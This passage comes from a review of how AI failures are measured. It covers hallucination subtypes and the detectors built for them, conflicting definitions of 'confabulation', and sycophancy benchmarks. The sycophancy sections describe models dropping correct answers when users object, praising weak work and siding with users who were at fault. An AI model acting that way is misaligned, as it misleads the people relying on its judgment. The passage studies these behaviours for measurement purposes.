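*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) has figures for such a calculation. In its experiments on models that search for answers, including 20% unanswerable questions in training raised the refusal rate from 0.5% to 29.3% and lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 42.5%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers therefore fell from 523 to 282, a 46% reduction, while correct answers fell by 47. If losing a correct answer is as bad as giving a wrong one, D is 47/523 and the net reduction is 37%. With 10% unanswerable questions, accuracy rose slightly and wrong answers still fell.

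Displacement can also be mostly harmless. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to decline 55.2% of the questions in one set, mainly ones it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

A model can also avoid errors by saying less. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six fixes for models that sometimes mention absent objects when describing images. Methods that reduced false mentions tended to reduce true ones too. Across the methods, the hallucination rate correlated with the share of real objects mentioned, at 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.70 on another. Two of the six did preserve the true mentions on the first benchmark. Fazli and colleagues used fairly small models and caution that they observed a pattern in the scores, not its mechanism.

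### Why the weights are hard to get

A developer who has measured r for every subtype could correct the reported figure by replacing the benchmark's shares with those from ordinary use. Without the shares from ordinary use, the developer knows only that the real reduction lies between the results for the worst and best subtypes. In the example with birthdays, summaries and letters, that range runs from a 20% increase in failures to a 90% reduction.

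Public measurements of these shares are rare. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had people label 800 exchanges from real conversations. Of the 251 hallucinations they found, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's input and 9 with the rest of the conversation. A fix that removed 80% of the factual conflicts and did nothing else would cut that total by 50%.

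But the conversations date from 2023, and the sample excludes story and code requests. The annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as a hallucination, and nine cases are too few to estimate a share precisely. These categories are also broad, so an invented birthday and a miscounted letter would both count as conflicts with fact.

User complaints are a poor measure of failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. People are especially unlikely to report a confident false answer they believe, so complaints probably misrepresent the mix of failures as well as their number. Potts and Sudhof knew of no comparable public data for current models. Companies can sample their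 own traffic, but they still need a grader that recognises every subtype of failure.

Rough weights may be enough to choose between models. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for 15 models. This changed the models' scores but not their ranking. A stable ranking does not help with a claim such as "81% fewer hallucinations", which depends on the absolute figures.

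### When failures are not equally harmful

Even correct shares can mislead, because they count a trivial error and a dangerous one equally. If hₛ is the average harm from one failure of subtype *s*, then

Reduction in harm = 1 − (Σ wₛhₛrₛ) / (Σ wₛhₛ)

Suppose in the earlier example a miscounted letter does ten times as much harm as either of the other failures, perhaps because the model is checking prescription codes. Total harm then rises from 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.7 before the fix to 0.02 + 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.12 after it. This is an 11% increase in harm, even though the number of failures fell by 12%.

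In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) compared AI systems' medical recommendations with specialists' ratings of the possible actions in 100 real consultation cases. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A perfect fix for harmful recommendations, including invented treatments, would therefore remove less than a fifth of the severe errors. Their score penalises both omissions and harmful recommendations, and gives severe errors more weight.

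*IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, also found more harm from omissions than from harmful advice in all six models it tested. We would expect this result if safety training shifted harm from advice to omissions, but comparing finished models cannot establish that it did.

An average can also completely hide failure on a small but important subtype. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* reported in 2019 that large groups of cases can dominate the overall score, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Similarly, some deception detectors have respectable average scores but almost no ability to catch one subtype of deception.

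When an attacker is deliberately looking for weaknesses, no fixed weighting of failure types is adequate, because the attacker chooses the mix. A classifier that Tramèr and Boneh trained against only the every-pixel attack averaged 44.9% accuracy across that attack and the concentrated one. Its accuracy was 16.4% when the attacker could choose whichever attack worked on each image.

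## Hallucination: missing knowledge, misused knowledge and unstable answers

A developer who reports a hallucination fix by subtype must first decide how to sort the false answers. One useful way is by whether the model had the right answer available. A model that never learned a fact needs outside information or more training, while a different prompt may be enough for one that learned the fact but failed to use it. Kim and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, propose a test that tries to separate these cases using only the model's answers.

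### Asking the same question again

The re-elicitation test starts with a factual question that a model has got wrong. The researcher asks it again in many ways, none of which adds a hint. Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases, three instructions asking for a short answer, and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The answers determine the label:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one attempt produces the right answer.
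- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt is right, but the model admits doubt in at least one.
- **Confabulation:** every attempt is wrong, and the model never admits doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that patients confidently give to fill gaps in memory. Each label applies to one question and one model, so the same question can be a semantic illusion for one model and a confabulation for another.

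Kim and colleagues applied the test to trivia and other factual questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the errors, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. These shares describe their test set, so they can't be used to weight the three types of error in ordinary use.

### What existing methods did for each subtype

They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received only the original questions, without the paraphrases or the labels. Seven of the 14 rely on some estimate of the model's uncertainty, and their average results were:

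| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |

The three columns differ most clearly in correction. If we pool them in the proportions above, these methods corrected about 20% of the errors they detected. Readers of a paper that reported only the pooled figure could not tell that the methods corrected almost no confabulations.

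Of the 14 methods, only those that bring in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%. These methods still corrected more semantic illusions than confabulations, although outside facts should help most when the model has none of its own. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacks the fact the model needs.

The detection results are less clear. Across all the methods, detection was 6% lower for confabulations than for semantic illusions, but the seven uncertainty-based methods missed both types of error at nearly the same rate. The share of errors missed also varied widely among those seven, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points.

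The most useful kind of signal seemed to depend on the subtype. Methods based on doubt in the model's wording were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no such wording. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those using internal activations detected confabulations best, while those comparing several answers corrected the most semantic illusions. Each of these groups has only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one, so the pattern is only a lead for further research.

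Some of the correction gap may also follow from the definitions. Gemma answered the median semantic illusion correctly on 17% of paraphrases, and Llama on 13%, but an error counted as a confabulation only if the model got every paraphrase wrong. Almost any disturbance to the prompt would therefore correct some semantic illusions and no confabulations. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't rephrase anything. This rules out leaked labels, but a 30% correction rate is less impressive if rephrasing the question would fix around 15%.

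### How much the labels depend on the attempts

An extra paraphrase can change a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a right answer still counts whatever the model says to later paraphrases. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model cannot access the knowledge. They found that the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases, when agreement with the labels from all 30 reached roughly 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They also checked that the paraphrases did not leak information that made the correct answer more likely.

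Neither check rules out lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and picks at random from 20 plausible answers. It has a 5% chance of being right each time, so over 30 independent attempts it has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of being right at least once. If it is, the question would count as a semantic illusion, and a developer would conclude that the model knew the answer. Real attempts are not independent, and many questions have far more than 20 plausible answers. Still, requiring more right answers than guessing would produce would be safer than requiring only one.

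The choice of instructions matters even more. When Kim and colleagues added a fourth instruction, which told the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4% and the share of answers expressing uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share of semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%. The added instruction eliminated nearly nine in ten confabulations without teaching the model any facts. The uncertainty-based methods missed 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 35.9% of semantic illusions.

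This relabelling creates a problem for the definition. A case counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt in any one attempt, even if it answered the original question with a confident falsehood, which is exactly what Kim and colleagues call a hallucination. The relabelling also complicates one of their main findings, that detectors give their highest scores to expressed uncertainty. They count this as a failure because they give detectors no credit for flagging answers that already admit doubt, but some of the flagged answers may not have admitted any.

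### What researchers count as hallucination

Few researchers make any of these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% included any factual error, 21% meant text that departs from a supplied source, and 4% meant contradictions within a response. Two papers could therefore both report a fix for hallucination but address entirely different types of failure.

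According to the audit's list of papers, 48 of the 91 concluded that correcting the errors requires new knowledge, at least in part. Only seven of those 48 had tested whether rewording the prompt removed the errors, although the test did not apply to some of the others. Some researchers may therefore have built retrieval systems for errors that a better prompt would have corrected.

Researchers seem to know about the problem. Kim and her co-authors surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new labels. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge as one of the most important ways to categorise hallucinations. The sample is small, and people who agree to answer such a survey may care more about definitions than other researchers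 do.

### Four routes to a wrong answer

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations by the step at which the model goes wrong. In one example, a model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. Its training data may have linked the record label more strongly to Clapton than to Stewart.

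Tong and colleagues call the learned associations that a prompt can activate "keys". The probability of an answer is then a sum over keys:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(key | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, key)

Suppose the record-label key has a weight of 0.7 and always leads to Clapton, while the All-Stars key has a weight of 0.3 and always leads to Stewart. The model will answer Stewart only 30% of the time, although it has all the knowledge it needs. This failure is called *context distraction*. In a *knowledge deficit*, even the right key leads to no single answer, as with the invented birthdays. With *wrong knowledge*, the right key consistently leads to a false answer. In *unstable inference*, competing keys have almost equal weight, so a small change can change the answer.

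They tested part of this account by training models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people and varying how often one fact appeared. More exposure shifted the models' later answers towards the person associated with that fact, but the effect varied widely. On their measure of preference, it grew from 0.013 to 0.564 in one model and only from 0.002 to 0.064 in another.

Tong and colleagues' detector deletes the phrase that most affects the model's choice between two candidate answers, then measures how the choice depends on the remaining phrases. Deleting a misleading phrase can let the right answer emerge, while deleting the evidence for a correct answer tends to make the model unsure. The table compares this method with the best result from each of three other families of methods, using Llama 3.1 8B. In ScientistQA, a model chooses between two scientists, and the "known" subset includes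 only questions for which the model demonstrably has the facts. DROP contains questions about a passage. The lower rows show how Tong and colleagues classified the errors in each set.

| | ScientistQA, known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | | | | |
| Deleting phrases | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Internal activations | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
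| Uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Comparison with evidence | 0.93* | 0.99* | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| **Share of errors** | | | | | |
| Context distraction | 57% | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Knowledge deficit | 15% | 43% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Wrong knowledge | 0% | 5% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Unstable inference | 26% | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

*With access to the scientists' full profiles.

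No family of detectors is best everywhere. One uncertainty detector has an AUROC of 0.79 on arithmetic problems but is not much better than guessing on ScientistQA. Publishing only one of the five columns as "hallucination detection" would mislead readers about the other four.

The pattern is better supported than its explanation. Tong and colleagues expect phrase deletion to work best on context distraction, and the results in the two ScientistQA columns fit this. But the method did best on TriviaQA, where context distraction accounts for only 11% of errors. Nearly half of the TriviaQA errors come from wrong knowledge, for which comparison with evidence should be the most direct check, yet phrase deletion beat it by 0.95 to 0.82. On GSM8K, context distraction accounts for 47% of errors, but phrase deletion did comparatively badly, perhaps because the distraction spreads over many steps of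 reasoning. Tong and colleagues assigned the error classes after the fact, using different rules for each benchmark, and they warn that the shares are not strictly comparable.

After training only on questions about scientists, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. All of these questions have the same two-candidate format, so the result is evidence of transfer between topics, not between subtypes. On GSM8K, combining phrase deletion with other signals raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82, which suggests that the signals detect partly different errors.

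### Semantic entropy

One of the uncertainty methods in that comparison, semantic entropy, is a well-known example of a detector that targets a single subtype. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations without knowing the right answer. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, describe the steps:

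1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness.
2. Use another model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ pₘ log pₘ, where pₘ is the total for group *m*.

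If a model gives five different birthdays with equal probability, the entropy H is log 5, or about 1.61. If three answers agree on one date and two on another, H is about 0.67. If all five agree, H is 0, whether the date is right or wrong.

Farquhar and his co-authors knew about this limit. They aimed the method at answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They excluded systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from faulty data. Their paper's title still uses the broader word "hallucinations".

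### Errors that repeat

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) call the excluded cases "stubborn" hallucinations and the arbitrary ones "transient". To isolate the stubborn ones, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions where a model's answers largely agreed. The detector then had to separate consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones.

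They also built EPGS, a detector for this purpose. It adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and checks how much this changes the gradient, which is the adjustment that training would make to the model's connections. The idea is that noise should barely affect a well-learned fact, because many different examples support it, but should affect a memorised error more. The table gives AUROC for both methods.

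| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all answers | Semantic entropy, consistent answers | EPGS, consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

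Semantic entropy got worse in four of the six cases and better in the other two, so Liew and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a collapse of uncertainty metrics. Semantic entropy's AUROC would have been close to 0.5 if every set of five answers had agreed perfectly, so the filter probably left in some disagreement. EPGS was best in all six cases, though sometimes by a tiny margin. It needs access to the model's internals, and it may flag true but rare facts, because a model may have memorised those in the same brittle way.

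Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, point to coincidental patterns in the training data as a reason models repeat errors so reliably. They invented 20,000 people and linked surnames to attributes such as birthplace, with an adjustable strength from 0 to 1. All the training data were correct. As the link grew stronger, the models increasingly guessed from the surname, and detectors, including linear probes and measures of uncertainty, lost much of their ability to separate false answers from true ones.

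The same pattern made refusal training less effective. Wang and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. When surnames were more strongly linked to attributes, the models refused less often and also recalled fewer facts about the people they did know. Larger models did no better. A developer who tested refusal training only on people whose names gave no clue to their attributes would have overestimated how well it works.

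For real models, they estimated the strength of an association by how often the subjects of a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and three other models were more confident and more consistent when the association was stronger. For two of the open models, detection also got worse as associations strengthened, and most detectors were barely above chance in the group with the strongest associations. They did not run those detectors on GPT-5, so their results don't show whether detection fails for that model.

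### Two meanings of confabulation

Farquhar's group and Kim and colleagues both use "confabulation" for a subtype of hallucination, but define it differently. Farquhar's group requires the answer to vary between samples, while Kim and colleagues require the model to be wrong however the question is rephrased, whether or not the wrong answer stays the same. The next table applies both definitions to a model that never expresses uncertainty.

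| What the model does | Farquhar's group | Kim and colleagues | Liew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a different wrong answer each time, however one asks | Confabulation | Confabulation | Transient |
| Gives the same wrong answer each time, however one asks | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Stubborn |
| Repeats a wrong answer to one wording but gets another wording right | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion | Stubborn |
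| Gives right and wrong answers to the same wording | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Transient |

The two uses of "confabulation" agree only in the first row. Semantic entropy is suited to the first and last rows, so "it detects confabulations" is a fair summary in Farquhar's sense. A reader who knows the word from Kim and colleagues would expect the detector to catch cases in the second row, which it can't do. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the difference in meaning can't be explained by separate groups being unaware of each other's work.

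The proposed causes also conflict. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors persist because the knowledge is missing or out of reach. Liew and colleagues attribute varying answers to missing knowledge and repeated ones to memorised errors. Both could be right about some cases, because a model can keep getting a question wrong without repeating the same answer. But replacing "hallucination" with a narrower word helps little unless the author also states the test behind it. For example, "the model gave the same wrong answer in all five samples" is harder to misread than "confabulation", though it is longer.

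### Contradicting a source and contradicting the world

The labels so far describe how a model reaches or repeats a wrong answer. Answers can also be classified by what they contradict. Bang and colleagues illustrate this with the Summer Olympics. If a document states that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and a user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the source. If a model trained on data up to September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Games were in Tokyo, the answer is out of date but consistent with its training data. They call the first case a hallucination and the second a failure of factuality, while many other researchers would swap the two labels.

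The difference matters for retrieval because a model can still misreport the documents it receives. This risk also applies to legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations. A test of whether answers match the documents would miss errors in the documents themselves.

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether detectors of one kind of error also detect the other. They evaluated 46 uncertainty estimators on four tasks with three older open models. RAGTruth contains responses based on supplied text, in which people marked unsupported passages. PreciseWikiQA asks for short facts from memory, LongWiki asks for long answers from memory, and NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist. The table shows the average AUROC of three estimators and of a crude baseline that counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response.

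| | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Response length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy was reasonably good at detecting hallucinations when models recalled short facts from memory. When responses were based on a source, it tended to rank faithful responses as more suspicious than unfaithful ones, and counting tokens worked much better. The ranking of all the estimators also changed from task to task. For a given model, rankings on different tasks had an average agreement of only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, agreement was 0.66 to 0.71 on the two Wikipedia tasks and about 0.3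 on the others.

Some of this drop may be due to response length rather than sources. RAGTruth responses average 194 tokens, while the reference answers in PreciseWikiQA average about six, and longer responses have more chances to include an unsupported claim. For one model, the share of responses containing a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. LongWiki is a fairer comparison because its answers are also long. Semantic entropy scored 0.54 there, so the drop to 0.42 is 0.12, compared with 0.26 when starting from 0.68.

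There was also some transfer across tasks. Claim-conditioned probability, which measures how much weight the model gave to alternative words that would contradict its claim, averaged above 0.6 on all four tasks. On RAGTruth, however, Mistral 7B raised the average with a score of 0.76, and the average for the other two models was little better than chance. Within RAGTruth, the estimators ranked in a similar order on passages that conflict with the source and passages that lack support in it. A developer choosing among these detectors might reasonably treat the two kinds of passage as one subtype.

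Different benchmarks may also count different units. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. They studied 154 responses in which several people had highlighted the false words. Sometimes one person's highlight fell entirely within a broader region that others had marked. If we treat that person as a detector, the same highlights score 0.03 when the boundaries must match exactly, 0.61 when overlapping characters count, and 1.00 when falling inside the region is enough.

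The ranking of two models can also reverse from one test to another. In figures that Bang and colleagues collected in 2024, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% when summarising news articles, while Llama 3.1 405B had 3.9%. On short questions from memory, 45% of the answers that GPT-4o attempted were wrong, compared with 27% for Llama. A buyer who wanted "fewer hallucinations" would therefore choose GPT-4o based on the first test and Llama based on the second. Refusals explain part of the reversal, because GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions and Llama declined 57%. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-4o gave about 526 right answers and 433 wrong ones, and Llama gave about 316 right and 116 wrong.

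A fix for one kind of error could make the other worse. Bang and colleagues report that models often fall back on common knowledge when a supplied text contradicts it. Training a model to rely more on its own knowledge could reduce false statements about the world, but it could also make the model represent documents less faithfully when they are wrong, out of date or fictional. Training it to follow documents more closely could have the opposite effects.

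## Sycophancy: agreement, praise and softened criticism

Researchers can't check much of what they call sycophancy against a reference, as they can check a summary against its source document. Nobody can look up how much praise a poem deserves or how gently to criticise it. Researchers have therefore measured sycophancy in very different ways, and they also disagree about which behaviours the label covers.

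### Eight kinds of sycophancy

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 and sorted the behaviours in them by target and explicitness. A model can defer to the user's position, meaning a claim or an opinion, or it can flatter the user as a person. It can do either openly, or indirectly through tone, framing and omission. They also split positions into verifiable and subjective ones, and personal matters into traits and emotions. This makes four targets, each with an open and an indirect form, for eight cells in total. The table shows an example from each cell and the number of papers that cover that cell. A paper can count in more than one.

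| Target | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifiable claims** | Drops a correct answer when the user objects (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| **Opinions and values** | Adopts the user's moral or political view (30) | Picks evidence that favours the user's view (16) |
| **Abilities and character** | Praises weak work (12) | Lowers its standards or defers in tone (1) |
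| **Feelings** | Endorses an emotional reaction whether or not it is warranted (11) | Holds back criticism that might upset the user (5) |

Softened criticism falls under the implicit treatment of abilities, which one paper covers, and of feelings, which five cover. These counts are rough because the review was not exhaustive. Still, a developer looking for a ready-made sycophancy test will mostly find tests of whether a model abandons correct answers.

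Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related topics. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The researchers agreed much less when rating 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean all the experts gave the same ratings.

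The average of all 106 ratings had a reliability of 0.960, but averaging that many ratings would produce this figure even if individual agreement were as weak as 0.184: 106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) ≈ 0.96. Two researchers picked at random may therefore use the word quite differently, even though the field as a whole has a stable ranking of behaviours. The 0.184 somewhat overstates the disagreement, because it is also lowered by experts' habits of rating everything a little higher or lower than others do.

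Experts rated deference to a user's position as sycophantic whether it was explicit (1.13 on average) or implicit (1.20). For behaviour towards the user as a person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit ones only 0.14. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone scored 0.21. The 0.14 average also covers harmless-sounding items such as mirroring the user's style, so it doesn't reflect the experts' view of softened criticism alone. Still, many experts would agree with a developer who left softened criticism out of a sycophancy test, even though a novelist who received such feedback would still not know what was wrong with the book.

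### Two benchmarks with opposite rankings

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged the answers. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, describes four levels of challenge. The mildest only contradicts the model, and the next three successively add a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation.

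*SycEval* counts any change in the correctness of a model's answer as sycophancy. It calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive". The overall rate was 58.19%, of which progressive changes made up 43.52 percentage points, so in about three quarters of the reported cases, models replaced a wrong answer with a right one. *FIGS* objects that this puts giving in to pressure and accepting a valid correction under one label. Even specialists can confuse the two terms. Ye and colleagues describe progressive sycophancy as agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in *SycEval*.

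Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. They tested four ways in which a model can protect it:

- **Validation:** reassuring users that their feelings or perspective are right.
- **Indirectness:** hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear advice.
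- **Framing:** accepting questionable assumptions in what the user wrote.
- **Moral:** taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For the first three, the score is normally the share of model responses that show the behaviour minus the share of human responses that do. On 3,027 requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%, for an average score of 0.50. To test moral sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues took Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. In 48% of these pairs, on average, the models told both narrators they were not in the wrong.

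The next table compares the three model families that appear in both benchmarks. The Claude figure for *SycEval* comes from a summary by the United Nations University. "User at fault" refers to Reddit posts in which readers blamed the poster.

| | *SycEval*, overall rate | *ELEPHANT* validation, advice | *ELEPHANT* validation, user at fault | *ELEPHANT* framing, user at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
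| ChatGPT-4o | 56.71% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet | 57.44% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Gemini | 62.47% | 0.52 | −0.01 | −0.21 |

Gemini is rated the most sycophantic model in *SycEval* and, according to Cheng and colleagues, the least sycophantic in *ELEPHANT*. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the types of sycophancy each benchmark covers. *SycEval* tests whether a model changes a verifiable answer under pressure, and *ELEPHANT* tests how it responds to people who describe personal problems. A model can therefore do well on *ELEPHANT* by telling a Reddit user bluntly that he behaved badly, and do poorly on *SycEval* by retracting a correct sum.

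This is probably part of the explanation, but the reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 5.76 percentage points separate the three models in *SycEval*. *SycEval* also counts corrections as sycophancy, so a model that starts with more wrong answers has more chances to raise its score. The Gemini models differ too, since *SycEval* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and *ELEPHANT* tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. And Gemini doesn't score lowest on every measure in *ELEPHANT*. Its validation score on ordinary advice, 0.52, is slightly above the average for all 11 models. *ELEPHANT*'s comparison of two Llama models may be stronger evidence. In earlier work the 8B model had twice the factual sycophancy rate of the 70B model, yet their social sycophancy scores were similar.

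### Measuring praise

Neither benchmark measures praise directly. A model that gives the right answer and calls the user a genius passes *SycEval*, as *FIGS* points out, and *ELEPHANT* scores emotional validation rather than compliments. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, built a separate measure:

Excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

How much praise is warranted depends on how good the user's contribution is and how well that user could be expected to do. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but not an engineer who has solved it.

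By this measure, praise was excessive in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 29.0% of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The rates differed greatly between topics. Claude praised excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry. A developer who tested only with chemistry questions would conclude that Claude almost never praises excessively.

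Vennemeyer and colleagues also checked whether the *ELEPHANT* metrics could serve as a measure of praise. Two experienced schoolteachers marked the responses they thought contained excessive praise. The new measure matched their judgments with an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.708 for the *ELEPHANT* metrics. The figures were 0.919 and 0.763 against the researchers' own labels, but the researchers had used labels of that kind to tune the new measure. Validation and excessive praise evidently overlap, but not enough for a lower *ELEPHANT* score to guarantee less flattery.

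The formula doesn't penalize too little praise, so a model that never praised anyone would score perfectly. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the real problem is poor calibration. When they sorted interactions into ten groups by how much praise was warranted, the average amount warranted rose nearly 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, while GPT-5.4's praise rose only about fourfold. A developer who cut all praise by half would improve the score, perhaps without realizing that the model was no better at telling good work from bad.

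### Three impressions of one chatbot

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues ran three studies in which 877 participants read conversations and rated how sycophantic the chatbot seemed, using statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". The final scale has eight statements that form three factors. Uncritical Agreement covers support for the user's view and a lack of challenge, Obsequiousness covers flattery and eagerness to please, and Excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation.

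A model with three correlated factors fitted the ratings better than a one-factor model. The researchers also found evidence of a general factor, which accounted for 70% of the variance in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third. That might suggest that a single tendency underlies both agreement and flattery.

However, the design of the studies could have produced much of this pattern. In the second and third studies, some conversations came from a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter, and the others came from one instructed to challenge the user, so the instructions changed agreement and flattery together. Assume that each set had the same number of conversations and that the two ratings were unrelated within each set. The gap between the chatbots in the second study would still have produced a correlation of about 0.50 between Uncritical Agreement and Obsequiousness, compared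 with the observed 0.61.

People also respond differently to each factor. In the second study, Obsequiousness correlated with lower trust in the chatbot (−0.26) and Excitement with higher trust (0.24), while Uncritical Agreement had no clear relationship with trust. A developer could lower the total score by making a chatbot less enthusiastic, but that would remove a quality people tend to like and leave the uncritical agreement in place.

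### Steering agreement and praise separately

We cannot tell from ratings of finished conversations whether agreement and praise come from one process in the model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the model's activations. The researchers used simple sums and factual statements, and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response included praise such as "You are fantastic". They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with a false claim.

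They compared three behaviours: sycophantic agreement (repeating a false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and praise. For each behaviour, they computed a steering direction at every layer (processing step) of the model by taking the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour.

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered in later layers. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both. The table shows the effects of steering in percentage points, averaged over layers. The side effect is the larger of the changes in the two untargeted behaviours. A layer counts as selective if the target behaviour changed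 by at least 3 points and by at least three times the side effect, with side effects below 1 point counted as 1.

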